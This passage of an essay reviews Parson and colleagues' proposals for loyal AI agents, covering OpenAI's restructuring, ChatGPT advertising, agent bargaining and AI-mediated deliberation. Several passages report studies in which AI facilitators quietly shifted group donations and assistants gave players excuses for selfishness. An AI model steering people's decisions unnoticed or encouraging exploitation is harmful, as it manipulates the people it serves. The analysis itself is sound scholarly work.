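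Parson and colleagues propose competing first with products that earn the largest rents or attract the most public anger, where customers would put up with a little inconvenience to switch. The newcomer would pass the rents on to its users. This is sensible, but rents are often large because entry is difficult. A product with moderate rents that users can easily leave might be a better first target than a social network that everybody's friends already use.

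### What happened to OpenAI

The authors cite OpenAI as a warning, writing that it became a for-profit corporation because it could not raise enough capital as a nonprofit. They were right about the motive. OpenAI expected to spend billions on computing, and Fortune (2019) reported that rivals with their own cloud businesses did not pay market rates for server time, and that Elon Musk, the largest early donor, had reduced his commitment. But the nonprofit did not itself become a for-profit corporation. In March 2019 it created a "capped-profit" partnership under its control. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) made a similar simplification, describing OpenAI as giving up its nonprofit status.

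Later events support the warning better than the original one did. OpenAI spent months on a plan to end the nonprofit's control, then abandoned it in May 2025 (O'Brien and Beaty, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, 2025). That October it made the commercial arm a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission and consider more than its shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and held 26 per cent of its shares at the time, slightly less than Microsoft. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, notes that the foundation can also stop the release of a model. But the caps on profit are gone, and every shareholder now gains in proportion to its stake, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI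 restructure*. In June 2026 the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026).

The cap was a real attempt to limit investors' returns from a successful AI company, and it lasted less than seven years. OpenAI had warned in 2019 that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". The foundation did become very rich. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times, gives that figure as the value of its stake at the end of 2025 and puts its grants that year at about $41 million. The stake was in shares rather than cash, and the restructuring was only two months old, so the small sum proves little about the foundation's future generosity. But the foundation's wealth now depends on the company's share price, which gives the body in charge of the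 mission a financial reason to want what other shareholders want.

### Paying for loyalty over time

Parson and colleagues dismiss advertising as a way to fund faithful agents, but OpenAI has since adopted it. ChatGPT began carrying ads in early 2026, and by October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the ad service, which was available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In August the ads were bringing in $1 billion a year on an annualised basis. That is about 2% of the company's annualised revenue in the autumn, according to a headline carried with EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

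OpenAI defends its ads partly on egalitarian grounds, arguing in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that they help keep a free version available to more than a billion people a week. This argument deserves a better reply than the 2019 paper gives, because a loyal assistant that only the well-off can afford would do little for equality. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company also says that it labels ads clearly and that they do not influence ChatGPT's answers. That may well be true, but a user who sees only her own conversations cannot check it. The stakes are higher than with a banner on a web page, since a review of 121 randomised trials, cited in Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), found AI models as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour.

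The authors' first alternative is subscriptions. They give a company a reason to please the person who pays, and some companies have publicly promised to keep ads out of their assistants, which suggests that the market can supply a little loyalty to users. But a fee alone does not guarantee it. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ads may appear in ChatGPT's paid Go plan as well as its free version. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), which models a company that sells both ads and subscriptions on its platform, points out that the company wants ad revenue to fund its service but must still give people a reason to pay for higher tiers. One way to do so is to keep the free assistant worse than it could be.

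An assistant could instead take a fee on the transactions it arranges, provided the fee is reasonable and fully disclosed. How the fee is calculated matters more than the authors acknowledge. At 2 per cent, the assistant's owner earns $24 on a $1,200 flight and $12 on a $600 flight, so the owner gains when the assistant recommends the more expensive one, even if everybody knows the rate. A flat fee per transaction removes that incentive, but the owner still earns money from unnecessary purchases.

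A co-operative fits the idea of a faithful agent best, since the users would own the company and its profits. The authors note that co-operatives have grown large in places with a tradition of them and helpful laws. But they have trouble raising capital, because outside investors usually want a share of the profits and some control, and a co-operative exists to keep both with its members.

The most unusual proposal is an "AI raider" that would at first compete as ruthlessly as anyone, but under a binding promise to change its behaviour later. It might hold strong intellectual property for a few years and then license it free to everyone. The authors suggest a new legal form for this, with better short-term protection than a patent or copyright in exchange for an expiry date that nobody could contest. OpenAI abandoned its profit cap, which shows why the raider's maker must not be able to revoke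 the promise. Even if the promise held, an AI technique released after five years could be obsolete, and the raider would keep the customers, data and computing power it had gathered.

### Opposition and policy

The authors expect established companies to try to make such a project fail early, for instance by selling attractive systems below cost. They have no firm answer beyond keeping access to money and expertise. The danger looks greater now than it did in 2019. O'Brien reports that OpenAI has been losing more money than it makes, while giving away a capable assistant to hundreds of millions of people. Whatever the company's motive, a small rival has to persuade users to pay for something they can get free.

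Investors are the next risk, because anyone who puts in money for profit may gradually distort the project's aims. Success could also replace the old centres of power with new ones "just as determined to sustain their position". The authors recommend vigilance, but that offers little protection against a shareholder with voting rights. They propose strict open-source review to guard against hackers, though they admit it would not remove the risk. They also think open organisations with public aims should find it easier to pool data than competing companies do, an advantage that could grow with size.

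If the model succeeded widely, fewer inventors would get rich, and innovation might slow. The authors respond that some financial rewards would remain, that people also invent and create for their own satisfaction, and that AI could take over much of the routine work of searching patents and papers, with the results going into the public domain. This is plausible for software and small improvements. It is less convincing for research that needs billions of dollars of equipment, which scientists' interest in their subject cannot fund.

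Private action may not be enough, so the paper lists possible policies: property rights in personal data, limits on how much data one company may hold, new forms of intellectual property and tougher antitrust enforcement. Data rights could easily disappoint, because a person who owns her data can sell it to the largest company in exchange for a small discount, and a newcomer would have to buy data too. A limit on holdings addresses market power more directly. The authors suggest starting in Europe's social democracies or in large developing countries with strong technical capacity. They also warn that a hostile government might fund the new systems early to corrupt them.

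None of these policies requires an assistant to be loyal. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* proposes holding AI agents to a fiduciary standard, the duty of loyalty that a trustee owes to a beneficiary. Companies might reply that nobody understands the systems well enough to guarantee loyalty, but the writer argues that this would be a reason not to deploy them. A fiduciary rule comes closer to the paper's second condition than any policy the paper lists, and tests like those of Wu and colleagues could help a regulator enforce it. Lawmakers have so far pursued narrower measures, such as US senator Edward Markey's bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors.

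Parson and colleagues do not expect their programme to prevent large-scale job losses, even if it succeeds completely, but think it might make them less destructive, or even welcome, if people's incomes no longer depended on employment. They compare this to health insurance, which is tied to jobs in the United States but not in other rich democracies. The comparison shows that societies can separate a benefit from employment, but paying for everyone's living costs is a far larger task than paying for their medical care, and the paper names no source for the money. Siddarth and colleagues are sceptical of any plan to automate first and share the proceeds later, arguing that such promises lack credibility when the people building AI do little about the balance of power in their own systems. Parson and colleagues do put power first, since they want users to control the technology before it takes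 their jobs, but this means their hope for the unemployed depends on the rest of the programme having already worked.

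## AI in group decisions and government

Parson and colleagues also want AI to help groups and whole states make decisions. A personal assistant has one client, but the people in a group or state disagree, so loyalty to them does not settle what the system should do.

Parson and colleagues expect a system's scope to narrow and then widen, like an hourglass, as it serves more people. A personal assistant might help with almost any part of one user's life. A group's agent serves more people but does less for each of them. It might only buy heating fuel for a housing co-operative, or organise a church's campaigns. A state's system would have a broader scope again, because governments deal with nearly everything their citizens have in common.

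The risks are greatest in government. Members who dislike a group's AI agent can leave the group, and a system that only buys fuel can do little harm elsewhere, but citizens cannot easily leave a state. "Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?" admits that centralising state control is an odd way to increase liberty. It answers that human government involves the same tension, and that liberal states use their power lightly and keep less legitimate powers in check. This is true of well-behaved states. But human officials can refuse an unlawful order, delay it or tell a newspaper about it, and a government that replaces them with software loses that check.

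### When loyal agents bargain

Suppose Ana and Ben own neighbouring shops and share a delivery van. Each has a faithful AI agent that negotiates over its use, either fairly or aggressively, with bluffs and threats to walk away. These invented numbers show what each owner gains from one deal, with Ana's gain first:

| | Ben's agent is fair | Ben's agent is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent is fair | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
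| Ana's agent is aggressive | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

If they deal only once, Ana does better with an aggressive agent whatever Ben's agent does. She gets 8 instead of 6 if Ben's agent is not aggressive, and 3 instead of 2 if it is. The same is true for Ben, so two perfectly loyal agents will earn their clients 3 each, although both clients could have had 6.

This changes when the agents deal repeatedly. Suppose there is always a 90 per cent chance of another deal, so that Ana and Ben can expect ten in all, and that each agent stays fair until the other turns aggressive, then is aggressive from then on. An agent that takes the larger share in the first deal gets 8, then 3 in each of the nine deals it can expect afterwards, for a total of 35, compared with 60 for staying fair. Fair dealing is now an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. But permanent aggression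 is also an equilibrium, since an agent that is fair to a permanently aggressive one gets 2 instead of 3. Agents loyal to Ana and Ben could therefore end up in either equilibrium.

Parson, Lempert and their co-authors want AI systems to recognise the worse equilibrium and steer people away from it with coordinated nudges. This could work when two agents deal with each other repeatedly, because once both have switched to fairness, neither has a reason to switch back. In a single deal, each side gains by ignoring the nudge. Even when nudges work, their effect may not last. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026), Møller, Galdeman and colleagues had 1,283 people play repeated games in small groups that could avoid a shared loss if enough members contributed. AI assistants that encouraged cooperation raised contributions, but the effect faded after a few rounds. Assistants that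 gave players excuses for selfishness had a larger and more lasting effect.

Loyal assistants could plausibly make such problems worse. People often avoid taking advantage of others out of shame or fear of gossip. An assistant has no such inhibition and can pursue small advantages all day, for instance by booking five restaurants and cancelling four at the last minute. Competition between users could make the agents harsher still. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain, which could lead to a "race to the bottom" that destroys much of the gain. Ana may be happy to deal fairly, but she has reason to choose a tough agent in case Ben does.

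Better technology may not help when AI agents are loyal to different people, because those agents will often be in conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes conflict between agents with different goals from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to act together. More capable AI should reduce miscoordination but could make conflict worse. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents overused a shared energy supply that would have renewed itself if they had used it moderately.

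Differences in quality between AI agents could also undermine the equality the authors hope for. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), sellers with weaker AI models earned 9.5 per cent less on average than sellers in negotiations where both sides had strong ones. Buyers with weaker models paid about 2 per cent more.

The best evidence against this pessimism comes from *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment in which 243 people negotiated in groups with different kinds of AI help. Groups gained the most in total when AI agents bargained on their own. People without an agent also benefited, because the agents made cooperative offers instead of exploiting them. So autonomous agents need not be predatory, but vendors and users can change how an agent bargains. The table shows why they might want to do so.

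### One shared AI or many bound agents

Parson and colleagues consider two ways to handle these conflicts. In the first, a single AI, accountable to the whole group, works out what everybody should do. It would have to know the preferences and values of everyone affected and which outcomes are feasible, which Parson and colleagues call "a tall order". People would also have reasons to mislead it. If the system adds up how strongly people feel, Ana could gain by claiming that her shop will close without the van. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn of this kind of exaggeration in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. A system that only asks people to rank the options is less exposed to it, but cannot distinguish a mild preference from a desperate need.

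The shared AI would also need a rule for dividing gains. Suppose the van is worth 12 to the two shops together, while without a deal Ana could earn 3 and Ben 1. An equal split gives them 6 each. If each first gets what they could have earned without a deal and they split the remaining 8 equally, Ana gets 7 and Ben 5, which rewards Ana for her better alternative. People can defend either split as fair, so somebody would have to choose one before the system could run.

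In the second design, many personal agents bargain under common rules. Each agent has more information about its own user than a central system could, which eases the information problem. The rules would require agents to seek the largest joint gain, deal fairly, and avoid shifting burdens onto people outside the negotiation. Agents would also have to give up destructive tactics, even when these would bring a one-time gain. In the van example, a fine of 3 for aggression would make fairness the better choice whatever the other agent did. But somebody would have to tell a bluff from an honest refusal. The rule would also have to bind everyone, since one exempt agent could take 8 from each fair agent it met.

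Parson, Lempert and their co-authors accept that this design needs some regulation of the whole group and that precise rules will be very hard to write. They do not know whether the mediators, content moderators and judges should be humans, AI systems or both. A powerful AI judge would bring back some of the dangers of the shared AI. The second design still looks like the safer place to start, because a judge only has to decide whether an agent broke a rule, while a shared AI has to determine what everyone wants.

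A bound agent must sometimes refuse its own user. The paper gives the example of a sexual predator who asks an assistant to find victims, estimate the risk of arrest and persuade victims not to report him. No liberal state weighs such wishes against other people's claims. Refusing is hard in practice because a criminal can divide a plan into requests that look harmless, such as asking for a building's floor plan on Monday and its guards' shift times on Thursday. To detect the pattern, an assistant would have to keep and judge records of its user's behaviour, and a repressive government would want those records.

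Groups can have destructive aims too, and Parson and his co-authors want shared systems to resist envy, malice, hostile stereotypes and escalating quarrels. This takes more judgement than refusing to help with a crime. For example, a strike deliberately escalates a dispute, so software designed to calm disputes could protect the employer.

### Giving civil speakers a larger audience

"Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?" makes two political proposals. In the first, AI would mediate between citizens, activists, politicians and parties. The system would assess how people argue during a debate. Those who were civil and moderate and gave reasons would gain influence and a wider audience, while those who relied on volume, personal attacks or outrage would lose both. The debate would then feed into collective decisions. Personal assistants might help people vote, or let them delegate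 their vote on a single issue to someone they trust. Citizens could also revise the system's standards of good and bad conduct over time.

Parson, Lempert and their co-authors admit that this manipulates people's incentives more than their commercial proposals do. One defence is that online debate is not neutral now, since it rewards people for being colourful and extreme. But a reward for moderation is much harder to justify than a penalty for abuse. The abolition of slavery was once an extreme demand, and a system that favoured moderate opinions would have given it a smaller audience. Unequal reach also fits badly with their aim of giving all citizens an equal opportunity to take part, because people trained in formal argument would probably score well.

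Whoever defines civility for an AI system that moderates discussion could use that definition to silence opponents without formally banning any speech. Parson, Lempert and their co-authors ask how to protect such systems from partisan capture, and how far the systems' rules should bind people where free speech is at stake, but answer neither question. They hope that many overlapping agents will dilute partisan aims. That hope may be justified for discussion platforms that people can leave, but the idea offers little protection if the state runs a single official channel.

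None of the main experiments on AI-assisted deliberation tested the most distinctive part of the proposal, which is to give civil speakers more reach. Researchers have tested other ways AI might improve debate. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on it with 5,734 people in Britain. Members of small groups privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used those predictions in a simulated election to choose which statements to show the group. Members then ranked the statements and criticised the winner, and the system produced revised versions.

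In 75 groups, the researchers gave one member some training and the promise of a bonus, and asked that person to write a statement to rival the AI's. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time. In the main experiments, groups became less evenly split, with the gap between the two sides' shares growing by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change. The AI's statements also reflected minority views. Minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average, and their views had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones.

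These results support the claim in "Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?" that AI could help turn citizens' preferences into collective decisions, and make the shared AI look more feasible for small groups. They provide less evidence about civil debate, because the participants wrote in private and never talked to each other. The Habermas Machine also does not check facts, so a misinformed group may agree on an inaccurate statement.

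In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested live discussion among 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Before discussing a policy by text, participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasoning, answered similar questions alone in writing, or watched an unrelated video. The researchers scored the discussions for qualities such as justification, respect and efforts to find agreement. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and about 62 per cent of them scored above the median video group. The benefit was mainly in groups whose members disagreed. Answering the questions in writing, without the chatbot, made no detectable difference.

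This is the most direct support for the authors' hope of more civil and substantive debate, and it didn't require restricting anyone's reach. One reason for caution is that the same AI model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores may have favoured a style it had encouraged. Li and colleagues did compare its scores with another model's and check a sample of 108 messages by hand.

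An AI that takes part in a group's discussion can influence the result without anyone noticing. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide donations among charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high, but participants preferred having them. Many said the AI made the discussion more inclusive, although it did not make speaking turns more equal. One type of facilitator lowered the share given to a women's charity by 5.5 percentage points compared with groups that had no facilitator. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them in their summaries. Nobody designed them to do this, but a partisan who controlled such a system could do it deliberately, and participants might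 well still think the AI was fair.

### Citizens set the goals and AI carries them out

The second political proposal addresses a conflict, described by the sociologist Max Weber, between rule by experts and rule by the people. Citizens would deliberate, perhaps with AI help, and agree on broad aims and principles. They would turn these into settings for an AI system's objective function, and the system would carry out the policy. Citizens would then review the results and adjust the settings. The authors compare the system to a regulatory agency, but with a clearer line between choosing goals and pursuing them.

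Suppose a city uses AI to schedule housing inspections. Residents decide how much weight to give to preventing serious injuries and how much to answering every complaint quickly. After a year they find that injuries have fallen but waiting times have doubled, so they adjust the weights. For this to work, they need reliable figures from someone other than the system's operator, and some way to tell whether the inspections caused the fall in injuries. They also have to expect cases their settings did not cover. Human agencies regularly make value judgements in such cases, and an AI agency would have to do the same or ask for guidance.

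There is a precedent, though without AI in charge. Tessler and colleagues (2026) describe how the United States changed its formula for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and other members of the public took part in repeated consultations, which led to a ten-variable formula that doctors and patient groups praised. This shows that the public can help set an explicit scoring rule even for a matter of life and death. But the process took 20 years, and the authors' proposal depends on citizens making such adjustments repeatedly. AI could help by making deliberation faster, provided it did not steer the outcome.

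In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) raise the deeper objection that the will of the people has no definite form for a procedure to measure. They argue that different procedures produce different reasonable pictures of it, so AI summaries of public opinion should guide debate but never be binding. This would rule out feeding such a summary directly into an administrative AI. The proposal could meet this objection if citizens or their representatives used the summary to prepare a choice and then voted on the AI's settings. Laws also come from an uncertain popular will, but citizens know which legislators voted for them and can vote those legislators out.

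Some citizens will lose under any procedure, and the system depends on them accepting the result. Political scientists call this losers' consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied it with 181 Americans and three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Some participants first gave a 45-minute voice interview to an AI. Some of those interviewed, and some of those not interviewed, explored a display of other people's predicted views, with recordings of those people describing their experiences. Everyone then saw a simulated decision that went against their own vote.

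The display increased trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how it was made by 0.77. It also increased willingness to comply by 0.34, though this result is less certain. The interview made people feel more heard but had little effect on most other measures. It also seemed to weaken the benefit of the display, which raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and took losing harder. Each of the four groups had fewer than 50 members, so these comparisons are rough.

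The study supports the idea that AI can make collective decisions more acceptable by showing people the reasons behind opposing views. To make the invented outcomes believable, however, the researchers selected profiles whose average support matched the outcome each participant would see. Participants therefore came to trust a decision that nobody had made, partly because they saw profiles chosen to fit it. The danger is that a government could use the same kind of display to win acceptance for a decision it had already made.

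In *Max*, Parson (2020) imagines a far more centralised system, in which an AI called Max would use taxes and subsidies to adjust prices across a whole economy and correct for pollution, market power and other market failures. Whoever defined social welfare for Max would have enormous power, and Parson leaves open whether democratic control would be possible.

### Keeping people able to take over

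For all these systems, Parson and colleagues require that AI not irreversibly remove human agency in any area of life. They also require people to monitor the systems and adjust them over time. Individuals would do this for their own assistants, and democratic groups would do it for any system that serves a group or the whole society.

The word "irreversibly" means that people may delegate a great deal as long as they can take it back. A legal right to take it back is not enough, because a city that has automated its inspections for 20 years may have nobody left who knows how to plan them. Parson, Lempert and their co-authors worry that if AI takes over settling disputes and upholding social norms, people may lose the skills involved and the sense that this work is their duty. The experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that AI can instead help people reason for themselves, if it asks questions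 and leaves the arguing to them. But the researchers measured only one discussion, held soon afterwards, so the results don't show whether anyone kept the skill.

In *Choose Your Agent*, participants most liked an AI adviser that left the decisions to them, but they then rejected or changed good offers, which reduced their groups' gains. An organisation that cares only about total gains will therefore be tempted to remove the human involvement that Parson, Lempert and their co-authors require. A city that wanted to resist this temptation could have its staff plan the inspections without the software for a few weeks each year. It would lose some efficiency but find out whether staff could still do the planning themselves.
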